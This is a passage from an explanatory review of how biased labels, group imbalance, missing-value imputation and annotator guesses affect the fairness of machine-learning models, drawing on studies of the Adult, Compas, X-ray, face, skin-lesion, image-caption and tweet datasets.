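| Folktables (not white) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
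| German (aged 25 or under) | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| NIH X-rays (women) | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Fitzpatrick17k (dark skin) | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

Removing 80% of the women from the Adult dataset barely changed the gap, whereas flipping 20% of their positive labels more than doubled it. Women make up 32% of the dataset and 11% of them have a positive label, so the flipping altered only about 0.7% of all the training labels, while the removal deleted about 26% of the records.

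Removing all the women did matter in Adult and in the X-rays. On Adult, it did as much damage as flipping a fifth of the positive labels. It did more damage with a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, where the gap rose from 0.10 to 0.30.

The comparison is also tilted slightly towards finding more harm from label bias. Flipping positive labels to negative directly lowers the share of positive cases that a model finds, which is what the equal opportunity gap measures, while removing people at random doesn't push that share in a particular direction. Ceccon and colleagues also measured the gap in balanced accuracy, the average of a model's success rates on positive and negative cases. By that measure, removing 80% of the dark-skinned patients from Fitzpatrick17k moved the gap from −0.01 to 0.04, while flipping 20% of their positive labels moved it only to 0.01, though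 flipping still did more harm on Adult.

### Why some datasets barely reacted

Compas and Folktables showed no statistically significant change with logistic regression, even when the researchers flipped every positive label in the group. Ceccon and colleagues explain this by proxies, which are features that reveal a person's group. None of the models received the group as an input. To measure how well the other features predicted it, the researchers trained a second model to predict the group and calculated its AUC. This is the probability that the model scores a random member of the group above a random non-member, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.69 for Compas and 0.68 for Folktables, compared with 0.93 for women in Adult and 0.998 for women in the X-rays.

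Suppose that people with a certain education and occupation have a 60% chance of earning over $50,000, whether they are men or women. A model that predicts the more likely outcome gives them all a positive prediction. If someone changes a fifth of the women's positive labels to negative, the recorded rate for these women falls to 48%. A model that can distinguish women from men then gives the women a negative prediction and the men a positive one. If the model can't distinguish them, its prediction depends on the combined rate, which is about 56% if 32% of the people are women, so everyone still gets a positive prediction.

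*The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (2023) derives the same result for missed diagnoses. The errors mainly affect the patients whose illness doctors missed only when images clearly reveal the group. Medical images vary widely in how clearly they do so. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports AUCs from 0.642 to 0.986 for predicting the group from the images, across eleven combinations of dataset and patient characteristic.

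The gap can stay stable even when a model gets much worse for both groups. After every positive label in the group was flipped, the share of defendants who did not reoffend and were correctly cleared by the Compas model fell from 85% to 22% for white defendants and from 68% to 7% for Black defendants. Another type of model, a support vector classifier, cleared nobody, so its equal opportunity gap was zero. The damage was smaller in Folktables, probably because only 11% of the people in it belong to the disadvantaged group.

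To check that proxies were responsible, Ceccon and colleagues deleted the features in the Adult dataset that were most closely related to sex, one at a time. As sex became harder to predict from the remaining features, flipping labels widened the gap less.

### When leaving a group out does it less harm

A group might be better off excluded from the training data if its labels are bad enough. Ceccon and colleagues compared flipping 20% of the positive labels with removing the group completely, and removal gave the smaller gap in six of the eight cases.

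Only one of the six differences, the one for unmarried people in Adult, is large compared with the variation between runs. Removal reduced that gap by 0.13, with a standard deviation of 0.06. For Crime, the reduction was 0.11, but the standard deviation was 0.17. The finding that exclusion is sometimes better therefore rests mainly on one group in one dataset.

Leaving unmarried people out of the training data helped the model find the high earners among them, even without artificial label bias. It found 29% of them when it trained on the original labels, 22% when a fifth of the unmarried people's positive labels were flipped, and 37% when it trained on no unmarried people at all. Only 7% of the unmarried people in the dataset have high incomes, compared with 45% of the married people, so a model trained on both presumably learns to predict low incomes for anyone whose record resembles an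 unmarried person's. A model trained only on married people can't learn this. Here the group's own records put its high earners at a disadvantage, even if every income in them is correct.

The researchers warn against treating their results as a general excuse to neglect inclusion. They suggest that when good data on a disadvantaged group are scarce, developers should use the data first to test models and only then to train them.

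### The Data Bias Profile

Outside the laboratory, a developer doesn't know what is wrong with her data. Ceccon and colleagues therefore propose a "Data Bias Profile", a summary of three measures that she can calculate from the dataset alone. They hope it will eventually help developers meet the European Union's AI Act, which requires them to look for bias but doesn't specify how.

Imbalance is measured as the advantaged group's share of the data minus the disadvantaged group's share. For men and women in the Adult dataset, this is 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36. Proxies are measured by the AUC for predicting the group.

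Label bias is harder to measure. The researchers train a model on the recorded labels and calculate the "separation difference":

SD = ½ [(AUC_a − AUC_d) + (AUC_a,d − AUC_d,a)]

Here AUC_a and AUC_d measure how reliably the model ranks positive cases above negative ones within the advantaged and disadvantaged groups. The other two terms compare cases across groups, so AUC_a,d is the chance that a positive case from the advantaged group ranks above a negative case from the disadvantaged one. Wrong labels make a group's cases harder to rank correctly, which should raise SD.

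In tests on artificially damaged data, each measure rose with the kind of bias it was designed to detect and stayed fairly flat for the other two. The main exception was Compas, where SD hardly reacted to flipped labels. The profile also gave some guidance on remedies. It showed strong proxies for marital status in Adult, and deleting the strongest one made the model much fairer. The same step had almost no effect on Folktables, where the proxies were weak.

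The test of SD was easy because randomly flipped labels make cases hard to sort. In the hiring example, where the model reproduces the raters' marks exactly, all four AUCs would be 1 and SD would be 0, despite the raters' mistakes. Accurate data can also produce a high SD if the groups really differ. Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to distinguish such differences from bias in the data, and they give no threshold for how much bias is too much.

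### Collecting more data with biased labels

Developers who discover a gap often respond by collecting more labels. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, studied what happens if the new labels are biased too. They used active learning, in which a program chooses which examples people label next, and compared five ways of choosing, three of them designed to reduce unfairness.

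In one experiment on the Adult dataset, the researchers treated income as a poor proxy for something else, such as a person's skills or contribution to the economy. They invented a "true" label by changing randomly chosen low-earning women to positive until women had the same share of positives as men. The model trained only on recorded income, starting with five women and five men and adding up to 200 labels. It was more accurate for women than for men when judged by recorded income, and in the main example this gap shrank as the data grew. The model was less accurate for women when judged by the invented labels, and that gap widened.

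The design guarantees some of this result. A model that predicted recorded income perfectly would be right about every man and wrong about the roughly 20% of women whose labels the researchers had changed, so better income prediction tends to widen the gap. In inventing the true labels, the researchers also assumed that equal shares of men and women deserve a positive label, which is a version of "we're all equal".

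The other experiment is more convincing because people supplied the labels. It used 1,471 Twitter posts, each rated for offensive language by about ten crowd workers. Li and colleagues trained the program on labels from whichever of each post's raters was most biased against African American English. They took the correct labels from an earlier majority vote by workers who had been instructed to consider the context. As the program collected more labels, the difference in accuracy between posts in African American English and other posts approached zero when measured against the training labels, but grew when measured against the majority vote. The experiment is a deliberate worst case, since few projects would rely on the most biased rater for every post.

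In both experiments, the biased labels also made the wrong group appear disadvantaged. Adaptive sampling, one of the methods, collects extra examples from whichever group the model serves worse. With these labels, it would have collected more examples of men and fewer posts in African American English. A method that collects labels for the cases where the model is least certain appeared to be the fairest of the five but was actually the least fair.

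### Clean test data and real errors

The test data in these experiments are cleaner than the training data but may still be biased. Ceccon and colleagues use "unbiased" to mean only a random sample of the original dataset. The labels in Compas come from a criminal justice system that may miss reoffending more often in some groups than in others, and software extracted the X-ray labels from radiologists' reports. The changes between runs are more trustworthy than the starting gaps, because every run is tested on the same kind of data. But if a group's original labels were biased, removing the group would also remove bad labels, and imbalance would look less harmful than it is.

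Sharma, Deshpande and Shah (2023) obtained a less dramatic result with a similar design. In *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, they removed people and flipped labels in five datasets, including Adult and Compas, to test methods meant to make models fairer. Many of those methods became much less fair and less accurate, while plain logistic regression stayed relatively stable. It looked stable partly because some of the other methods varied wildly. Their most detailed results were for Compas, where Ceccon and colleagues also found little change in the gap.

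Artificial errors are random, while people's errors usually follow a pattern. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (Parikh, Das and Feragen, 2025) avoided this problem by using real errors. In its dataset of breast cancer scans, each tumour has one outline by expert radiologists and another by a computer program. The program's outlines are less accurate for younger patients. The researchers trained models on 349 patients from each of three age groups, so differences in group size could not explain a gap. They scored each model from 0 to 1 by how much its outlines overlapped with the experts'.

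Models trained on the experts' outlines had a gap of 0.040 between the best and worst age groups. With the program's outlines, the gap was 0.066, or 66% larger. Biased labels also distorted the test. When the researchers used the program's outlines to test the models trained on the experts' outlines, the gap appeared to be 0.056 instead of 0.040.

Replacing only the experts' easiest outlines with the program's versions made less difference, as one would expect, because the two were already similar. The gap was 0.042 when the replacements were for younger patients and 0.057 when they were for older patients. The paper describes the 0.057 result as no meaningful change, although it is 43% above the baseline.

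Label bias does not explain the original gap of 0.040. The gap was still 0.036 when each age group had the same number of easy and hard cases. Tumours in the younger patients were 66% larger on average and varied more in size, and the researchers conclude that these cases are harder to learn. Some unfairness can therefore remain even when the groups have equal numbers of cases and experts have drawn the labels.

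### Where imbalance matters most

The strongest evidence for imbalance comes from face recognition. In *Frequency Matters*, Huber, Boutros and Damer (2025) trained a model to decide whether two photographs show the same person, a task where guessing would be right half the time. They used about 300,000 images from each of four ethnic groups, then trained four more models, leaving out a different group each time.

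| Group in the test | Accuracy after training on all four groups | Accuracy after training without this group |
|---|---|---|
| African | 92.9% | 80.3% |
| Asian | 93.3% | 84.0% |
| Caucasian | 95.7% | 90.9% |
| Indian | 94.0% | 90.2% |

Without African faces in training, the error rate on African faces nearly tripled, from 7.1% to 19.8%, while accuracy on the other groups fell by about one point or less. The effect on African faces is large, but it comes from removing a whole group, which also mattered for women in the Adult dataset. A model trained on equal numbers of faces from all four groups was still almost three points less accurate on African faces than on Caucasian ones.

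Results for skin images are more mixed. Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, trained models to recognise malignant lesions on equally sized datasets with different proportions of men and women. A standard model trained mostly on men did worse on women than on men, but one trained on 95% women did about equally well on both sexes. Younger patients got the best results whether the training data were mostly young, mostly old or evenly mixed. The researchers ran no significance tests, so small differences between their models mean little.

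The shortage of dark skin in these collections is much more severe. *A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias in Skin Cancer* (2026) found that the two darkest of six skin types made up 7.94% of 17,728 images from a large public archive. The second-darkest type had 8 images of melanoma, while the darkest had 215. This odd difference may be partly a measurement error, because the skin types came from pixel colour. *Exploring the Impact of Skin Color on Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2026) warns that a dark lesion can dominate this kind of measurement.

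*The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness* (2025) found that classifiers could still be biased by skin tone after training on balanced data, and that training on a single skin type helped. The review *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* describes a 2021 experiment in which Aggarwal trained one model on 150 images of lighter skin and another on 150 images of darker skin. The model trained on lighter skin was better at telling melanoma from another skin cancer. With so few images, the difference could be due to chance or uneven image quality.

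An important difference between these tasks is the number of examples left, which percentages don't show. After Ceccon and colleagues removed 80% of the women from the X-rays, about 2,300 women remained in the training data, which may well be enough to learn from, whereas eight melanomas are too few. The number of examples a model needs also depends on how much it can learn from other groups. More education tends to mean a higher income for both men and women, so a model that predicts income can learn much of what it needs about women from men's records. A face recognition model has to learn which details distinguish one person from another, and those that work for one group may be less useful for another.

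The labels of face and skin images are also easier to check than a rater's opinion. Developers can usually establish whether two photographs show the same person, and doctors can settle many questions about a skin lesion with a biopsy, so adding examples helps, as it did for the smile detector.

Imbalance can also prevent researchers from finding out whether a model is fair. Most patients in HAM10000, a widely used collection of skin images, have one of the two lightest skin types, so *Exploring the Impact of Skin Color on Skin Lesion Segmentation* could draw only cautious conclusions about darker skin. *Predictive Representativity* (2025) tested models trained on that collection with 165 new images from Bogotá, 58 of which showed darker skin. The largest difference between lighter and darker skin was in precision, the share of lesions flagged as malignant that really were. A sample of 58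 is too small to measure such a difference well, which supports the advice to use scarce images for testing first.

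## Experiments on filling in missing values

A dataset can include plenty of people from every group, with accurate labels, and still lack some facts about them. Applicants skip questions, clinic staff forget to ask them, and files get lost. Most training methods can't handle blank fields, so developers have to drop the incomplete records or fill in the missing values. Either choice can change how a group appears in the data.

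Missing values can go unnoticed. *Still More Shades of Null* (Arif Khan, Herasymuk and colleagues, 2025) mentions a job application form with "AL", for Alabama, selected by default. Anyone who skips the question is recorded as living in Alabama, and the record looks complete.

### Why values are missing

Statisticians classify missing values by what made them missing, using a scheme that Donald Rubin proposed in 1976. Arif Khan and colleagues explain it with the salaries of job applicants. If administrative errors delete some salaries, regardless of who earned them, the salaries are "missing completely at random". If applicants with less experience tend to withhold their salaries, and the form records experience, the salaries are "missing at random". That name is misleading because it means recorded facts explain the gaps. If applicants with low salaries withhold them in the hope of a better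 offer, and nothing else on the form accounts for this, the salaries are "missing not at random".

When salaries are missing completely at random, the remaining ones are a representative sample. When recorded experience explains the gaps, a developer can estimate a missing salary from applicants with similar experience. But when low earners hide their pay, the applicants who report a salary tend to earn more than those who don't. *Fairness and Missing Values* (Martínez-Plumed, Ferri and colleagues, 2019) points out that a statistical test can show that values are not missing completely at random, but no test can distinguish the other two cases, because that would require the missing values.

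Values are often missing at different rates for different groups. Women who suspect pay discrimination may withhold their salaries more often than men, and public agencies often have fuller records on people who rely on their services.

### What common treatments do to a group

Suppose a lender has records on 500 people in Group A, whose incomes average 30 (in thousands of dollars), and 600 people in Group B, whose incomes average 60. Every income in Group B is on file, but 40% of those in Group A are blank. If the blanks are random within Group A, the 900 recorded incomes average 50. A developer who fills the 200 blanks with this overall mean gives Group A a recorded mean of

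0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 50 = 38

and the gap between the groups shrinks from 30 to 22.

This could help or harm Group A. A lender that requires an income of 40 would find all 200 people eligible, including some who can't afford the loan. An agency that pays a benefit to people with incomes below 40 would turn all 200 away.

The table compares this with two other simple treatments. The last column covers the case where low earners leave more blanks, so the missing incomes average 24 and the recorded ones average 34. Group A's true mean is 30 in both columns.

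| Treatment | Group A's recorded mean, blanks random within the group | Group A's recorded mean, low earners leave more blanks |
|---|---|---|
| Drop incomplete records | 30 | 34 |
| Fill with the overall mean | 38 | 41 |
| Fill with the group's own mean | 30 | 34 |

Dropping records also cuts Group A from 45% of the data to 33%, so the developer has created a dataset imbalance. Filling in missing incomes with the group's mean avoids this but gives 200 people the same income. It also requires knowing who belongs to which group. *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* (2022) found that filling in medical data separately by group can make a model less fair, and that the better strategy depends on why the data are missing.

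For categories such as occupation, developers often fill blanks with the mode, the most common value. If that is a job done mainly by men, women who left the field blank will be recorded as doing it.

Other treatments use the rest of the record. Nearest-neighbour imputation finds the most similar people whose incomes are known and averages those incomes. If someone in Group A has five nearest neighbours and two of them belong to Group B, the filled-in income will typically be about 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 60 = 42. As *A Quantitative Evaluation Framework for Missing Value Imputation Algorithms* (2013) describes it, multiple imputation draws each missing value from a suitable probability distribution and repeats this to produce several completed datasets. If an analysis gives very different results on each dataset, the missing values matter a lot. A popular version is MICE (multiple imputation by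 chained equations), which predicts one column at a time from the others and cycles through the columns repeatedly.

Learned models include missForest, which predicts missing values with random forests, and GAIN, which trains one neural network to fill in values and another to detect which values were filled in. All of these methods learn from recorded values, so a group with few recorded values has less influence on the result. They also can't detect that the missing incomes average 24 instead of 34 unless something else in the records indicates it.

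*An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation* (2025) describes a comparison of 19 methods on 15 datasets, in which MICE did best for most datasets and rates of missing data. The comparison didn't cover fairness.

Some developers add a field that marks which values were missing, so a model can treat them differently. This field can become a proxy for a trait such as disability. If applicants with disabilities often skip a question about it, a model may learn to reject people who skipped the question.

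### How accurately the methods restore deleted values

Researchers can measure the errors in filled-in values by deleting known values. Zhang and Long (2021) did this in *Fairness in Missing Data Imputation* with the Compas records and two medical datasets, using 11 rules for deleting values and seven methods for filling them in. They repeated each experiment 50 times. In Compas, they deleted values from five of ten numerical features, including age and the number of prior crimes.

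They scored each method by its mean squared error, with each feature scaled to a variance of 1, and compared the scores between groups. The table gives the results when half the values were missing completely at random. The last row is a baseline that fills each blank with the mean for the person's group.

| Method | Extra error for men, compared with women | Extra error for Black people, compared with white people |
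|---|---|---|
| MICE | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| missForest | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| GAIN | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Group's own mean | 0.56 | 0.54 |

Zhang and Long call this severe unfairness, and the differences are large. But the last row suggests that the filling methods did little to cause them. The values for Black people and for men vary more, so any guess near the average will miss by more for them. Most of the elaborate methods hardly reduced the gap compared with the baseline. Zhang and Long later proved, in *Fairness-Aware Missing Data Imputation* (2022), that some gap remains even if a method fills in values from their true distribution. They also built a method that reduces the gap.

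The extra error for men also depended on which group had more missing values. With missForest, it rose from 0.51 to 0.79 when 90% of men's values and 10% of women's were missing, and fell to 0.35 when the proportions were reversed. It fell in the reversed case with all seven methods, but rose in the first case with only four.

### Dropping records or filling them in

An inaccurate guess about someone's age doesn't necessarily lead to an unfair decision. Zhang and Long therefore trained random forests on the treated Compas data to predict reoffending, and tested them on unaltered records. They measured unfairness as the difference between groups in false positive rates plus the difference in false negative rates. With complete training data, this total was 0.16 between men and women and 0.29 between white and Black people.

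Dropping incomplete records kept the figure for men and women between 0.14 and 0.17 under ten of the 11 deletion rules. The other rule deleted 90% of men's values and 10% of women's, leaving at most a tenth of the men's records complete. Under that rule, dropping gave 0.26, compared with 0.13 to 0.15 for MICE, missForest and nearest neighbours. Dropping did no harm when most of the women's values were missing instead. Its average across all 11 rules was 0.17, almost the same as with complete data, so the average alone doesn't show the one case where the choice of method mattered.

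Filling in missing values sometimes produced much smaller fairness gaps than using complete data, but mostly by making the model less accurate. Under one deletion rule, the models trained on data filled in by MICE, missForest and nearest neighbours had gaps of 0.02 or less but were right only 46% of the time, while predicting that nobody will reoffend would be right about 55% of the time. Zhang and Long describe this pattern as a trade-off between accuracy and fairness, but a court has no use for a model that performs equally badly for everybody.

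Martínez-Plumed and colleagues studied values that were already missing from Adult, Compas and the passenger list of the *Titanic*. They measured the demographic parity gap in recorded outcomes separately for complete and incomplete records. In Adult, 7.4% of records were incomplete. The share earning over $50,000 was 19.9 percentage points higher for men than for women among complete records, and 11.2 points higher among incomplete ones. The gap was smaller among incomplete records for both characteristics examined in each dataset. They concluded that incomplete records are "fairer", and criticised popular fairness toolkits for discarding them.

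Arif Khan and colleagues object that only a model's decisions about people can be fair or unfair, not the records. In Adult, the blanks are mostly in the fields for occupation and type of employer, so the gap may also be smaller because many of the people with blanks have no job. Few of them would then earn over $50,000, which limits how large the gap between men and women can be.

The incomplete records also made little difference to the models. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues trained decision trees, which can handle missing values directly, with and without the incomplete records. Including these records reduced the gap in four of the six comparisons, but every difference was smaller than the standard deviation across the 100 repetitions. They then filled in the missing values with means and modes and tried six types of model. This generally improved accuracy compared with dropping the incomplete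 records, but its effect on fairness varied. *FairPrep* (2019) found that filling in missing values did not make models less accurate or less fair for people whose records were complete.

Arif Khan and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, which combined 15 treatments, seven datasets and six types of model in 29,736 runs. Many earlier experiments had deleted values from arbitrary columns, but this team tried to imitate the way people withhold information. In a diabetes dataset, for example, one rule deleted the family history of 20% of women and 10% of men. Another deleted it for 25% of people with diabetes in the family and 5% of those without.

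Most treatments left the equal opportunity gap close to that of a model trained on complete data, which was about 20 points in a bank's marketing data and close to zero in a dataset on heart disease. But BoostClean, which chooses how to repair the data while it trains the model, roughly halved the gap in the bank data and almost eliminated a 10-point gap in a dataset on incomes. On the income data, however, it scored 0.08 lower than other methods on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1.

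Arif Khan and colleagues advise developers not to drop incomplete records, and call dropping the least effective strategy for accuracy, fairness and stability. Their evidence on accuracy is good. In the diabetes data, dropping lowered F1 by as much as 0.1. Their fairness results don't fully support the advice, because dropping made the model fairer in the bank data when values were not missing completely at random. They suggest that this can happen when disadvantaged people withhold information that would hurt their chances.

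They also calculated the correlation between each treatment and fairness across their runs. For dropping, it was between −0.02 and 0.03, depending on why values were missing. This could mean that dropping has no effect on fairness, or that it improves it in some datasets and reduces it in others. The bank result suggests the second, so a developer would learn more from testing both treatments on her own data than from the pooled correlation.

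A method that restores values equally well for each group doesn't necessarily produce a fair model. In the diabetes data, four methods did this almost perfectly under one deletion rule, but the resulting models had equal opportunity gaps of 4 to 12 points. Fairness also changed unpredictably when values were missing for different reasons, or at different rates, in training and in use. The detailed results on these mismatches come from a dataset of only 952 people, so some of the variation may be due to chance.

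Running time probably influences the choice of method as well. On the largest dataset, filling in medians and modes took about a second, while the slowest method took 29 hours.

A developer can also write out a record as text and ask a language model for the missing field. Neither Zhang and Long nor Arif Khan and colleagues tested this. The methods they tested learn from the table, whereas a language model also draws on the text it was trained on. It might estimate a lower income for someone with a woman's name even if men and women in the table earn the same. Deleting known values and comparing the errors by group would reveal this, as with other methods.

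### Measuring a gap from incomplete records

Missing values can also distort a fairness test. Zhang and Long (2021), in *Assessing Fairness in the Presence of Missing Data*, studied the effects of testing models for fairness only on complete records. A model can be equally accurate for men and women with complete records but much less accurate for women overall if outcomes are harder to predict for women with incomplete records.

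One remedy is to give more weight to people who resemble those with incomplete records. A defendant with a complete record counts four times if people like her have a 25% chance of having one. The developer has to estimate these chances, and weighting by poor estimates can do more harm than not weighting at all. Zhang and Long deleted values from Compas, measured the difference in accuracy between men and women on the complete records, and compared it with the difference in a separate set with nothing missing. The table shows the average error in percentage points. Logistic regression and the support vector machine are two ways of estimating the chances.

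| What the gaps depend on | No weights | True chances | Logistic regression | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (completely random) | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Recorded facts | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 46.5 |
| The missing values | 5.3 | 3.8 | 5.1 | 9.6 |

Logistic regression had an advantage in the middle row because the researchers had used a logistic formula to delete the values. In the last row, only the true probabilities helped much, and nobody knows those outside an experiment. Simulations in the same paper showed that the error also grows as the groups become more unequal in size.

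### When race itself is missing

Sometimes the blank field is the one that says which group a person belongs to. American law generally prevents lenders from asking about race on car loans, for example, which makes it hard to check whether they discriminate. Analysts often infer race from surname and address instead, with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It does by formula what a clerk with only a surname does by guesswork:

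P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

The first term on the right comes from census tables that show the racial make-up of people with each common surname. The second is the share of all people of that race who live in the area. The symbol ∝ means the analyst scales the results so that the probabilities for all races add up to 1. Suppose half of the people with a surname are Black and half are white, and an area has three times as large a share of the country's Black population as of its white population. Someone with that surname who lives there has a 75% chance of being Black. The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surname and area are unrelated.

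Many analysts then assign each person to the most likely race. To see how mistakes affect a measured disparity, suppose a lender approves 60% of 200 Black applicants and 80% of 600 white applicants, a gap of 20 percentage points. The method assigns 60 people in each group to the wrong race. The table gives the number approved in two cases.

| Applicants | Number | Approved, if mistakes are unrelated to approval | Approved, if approval also depends on area |
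|---|---|---|---|
| Black, inferred to be Black | 140 | 84 | 75 |
| White, inferred to be Black | 60 | 48 | 33 |
| Black, inferred to be white | 60 | 36 | 45 |
| White, inferred to be white | 540 | 432 | 447 |
| Measured gap | | 12 points | 28 points |

If the method's mistakes in inferring race are unrelated to approval, they mix the two groups together and make the approval gap look smaller than it is. But the method tends to misclassify Black people who live in mostly white areas and white people who live in mostly Black ones. If the mostly white areas are richer, the people it infers to be Black will be poorer than Black applicants in general, and the gap can look larger than it is. Asking a sample of applicants for their race would show whether the method understates or overstates the gap.

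An analyst can avoid assigning each person to a single race by counting someone with a 75% chance of being Black as three quarters of a Black applicant and one quarter of a white one. However, this can hide a real gap in approval rates. Suppose two applicants have the same surname and live on the same street, so the method gives each a 50% chance of being Black. The lender approves one, who is white, and rejects the other, who is Black. Each counts as half a person in both groups, so both groups have an approval rate of 50% and the measured gap is zero.

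## Studies of how annotators label ambiguous material

An annotator's guess looks like any other label, so researchers looking for guesses start with material where annotators could hardly have known the answer and examine what they wrote.

### Gender in photographs that do not show it

COCO is a large collection of everyday photographs, each with five captions by crowd workers. Developers use it to train and test systems that recognise objects or describe pictures. *REVISE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool that searches such collections for signs of bias. One check picked out images in which a person's gender was unlikely to be identifiable, either because the person covered fewer than 1,000 pixels or because software could not find a face. In COCO, 77% of these images were labelled "male". In a sample of 100,000 images from OpenImages, another large collection, the figure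 was 69%.

The setting seems to have influenced the annotators' guesses. Among these images, they chose "male" 4.5 times as often as "female" in outdoor transport scenes, 2.9 times as often on sports fields and in parks, and only 1.2 times as often in shops and restaurants. Wang and colleagues conclude that annotators default to "male" when they can't identify the gender, and take cues from the background.

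The 77% overstates how far annotators default to men, because COCO has more men than women. For *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021), workers labelled 28,315 people in COCO. They called 47.4% of them men and 23.7% women, according to Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023), in *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*. Men were therefore two thirds of the people who got either label, and annotators who guessed in that proportion would have produced 67%. The excess of about 10 points is a fairer measure of the default, though only a rough one, since the 77% counts images and the 67% counts people. There may also really have been more men on the sports fields. And annotators can sometimes tell a person's gender without seeing the face, as when a woman in a long dress has her back to the camera.

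An annotator who knew only that two thirds of the people were men would be most accurate if she guessed "man" every time. She would label about 67 of every 100 people correctly, and the 33 she mislabeled would all be women. Similarly, if an annotator fills in every missing occupation with the most common one, the people she mislabels will all be those with less common occupations.

Nobody actually chose "male" for the COCO images. Researchers derived the label from the captions, by a rule that made an image male if at least one caption said "man" and none said "woman". One guess could therefore decide the label even if the other four writers avoided the question. Suppose each writer has a 20% chance of writing "man" about a snowboarder in a helmet and goggles, and otherwise writes "snowboarder". The share of such images that end up male is

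1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

If the rule had required three captions to include "man", the share would have been 6%. Some of the annotators' apparent bias may therefore come from how researchers combined the captions.

### Captions that go beyond the picture

Captions also contain guesses about people's jobs, families and motives. In *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset*, van Miltenburg (2016) examined a collection of over 30,000 photographs with five descriptions each. Other researchers had assumed that descriptions collected this way contained only what the image showed. One photograph shows a blonde woman and a bald man with crossed arms standing and looking at each other. One worker described it in roughly those terms. Two wrote that the woman's boss was scolding or criticising her, another that a manager was discussing an employee's performance, and another that employees were talking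 about work.

Van Miltenburg calls such additions "unwarranted inferences", statements about the people in an image that go beyond what the image shows. This is annotator imputation, though he doesn't use that term. He sorted the examples he found into six kinds.

| Kind of inference | Example |
|---|---|
| Activity | Two people talking become a manager and an employee discussing job performance |
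| Ethnicity | Dark-skinned people become African American, wherever the photograph was taken |
| Event | People sitting in a gym are watching a game |
| Goal | A man fastens his climbing harness in order to have some fun |
| Relation | Older people near children are their parents |
| Status or occupation | A man in a workshop is a graphics designer |

Many of these guesses are harmless, and some are probably right. Van Miltenburg worries that stereotypes may push the guesses consistently in one direction, so that a system trained on the captions learns that bosses are men. He found his examples by looking through part of the collection, and gives no figure for how common they are.

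He did count cases of a related habit, mentioning race only when it seems unusual. Among photographs with the word "baby" in their captions, he identified 504 white, 66 Asian and 36 Black babies. His search found captions that marked race for five of the white babies (1%), three of the Asian babies (5%) and four of the Black babies (11%). The pattern is plausible, but it rests on 12 photographs.

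In a follow-up, *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions*, van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen (2017) tested whether these habits were peculiar to English-speaking workers. They compared English, German and Dutch descriptions of the same 1,014 photographs, with 5,070 descriptions in each language. Dutch and German workers made unwarranted inferences too, especially about women with infants, whom they often described as the infants' mothers. Workers in all three languages called an older woman in one picture the grandmother. A German worker described two airline stewards in trouser suits as lesbians. The study again gives no rate for these inferences. The three groups of workers also have fairly similar cultures, so the results don't show that people everywhere make the same assumptions.

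The Dutch descriptions also show that details annotators add beyond what is visible in a picture are sometimes correct. One photograph shows a man by a pond in Paris. A Dutch worker correctly named the Tuileries garden, while an American thought the monument in the background was in Washington. Both drew on memory, and only someone who knew where the photograph was taken could tell which was right.

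Estimates of how often annotators make inferences depend partly on what counts as an inference. For *Face2Text* (2018), Gatt, Tanti and colleagues collected 1,400 descriptions of 400 faces from 185 volunteers. One volunteer described a serious-looking man with the single word "criminal". Members of the research team checked a subset and judged that 46% of the usable descriptions contained something inferred from outside the image. They agreed only moderately on the 20 descriptions that all of them checked, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.48, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of them considered a person's age an inference, while others thought it was visible in the face.

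### Tweets in African American English

African American English (AAE) is a set of dialects used by many Black Americans and some other people. Some words that are offensive from an outsider are ordinary between AAE speakers. An annotator who sees only the text of a tweet has to make assumptions about who wrote it and how they meant it.

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied two collections of labelled tweets, one of about 25,000 and the other of about 100,000. They used a model of word frequencies to estimate how likely each tweet was to be in African American English. That likelihood correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and at 0.35 with "abusive" in the larger one. Its correlation with "hate speech" in the smaller collection was slightly negative.

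They then trained a classifier on each collection. The first classifier wrongly flagged 46% of inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English. The second wrongly flagged 26% and 4.5%, respectively, as abusive. These errors are measured against the annotators' own labels, so the classifiers flagged many AAE tweets that the annotators had accepted.

The correlations don't establish that the annotators were wrong. The collectors of the smaller dataset started with search terms from a database of hate speech, which may have brought in AAE tweets that weren't typical of the dialect. Sap and colleagues also assumed that the average tweet is equally toxic in each dialect, which is a version of "we're all equal".

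Their experiment is better evidence, because it changed what annotators knew and kept the tweets the same. Separate groups of workers rated 1,351 tweets, with five ratings per tweet in each group. One group saw only the tweet. Another also saw its likely dialect and was told to think of dialect as a proxy for the author's race. A third group was encouraged to consider the author's likely race. The table gives the share of ratings of AAE tweets that were "yes" rather than "no" or "maybe".

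| What the workers knew | Could be offensive to anyone | Offensive to the worker |
|---|---|---|
| The tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| The tweet and its likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| The tweet and the author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

On average ratings, every difference from the first row was statistically significant except the effect of dialect on whether workers were offended themselves.

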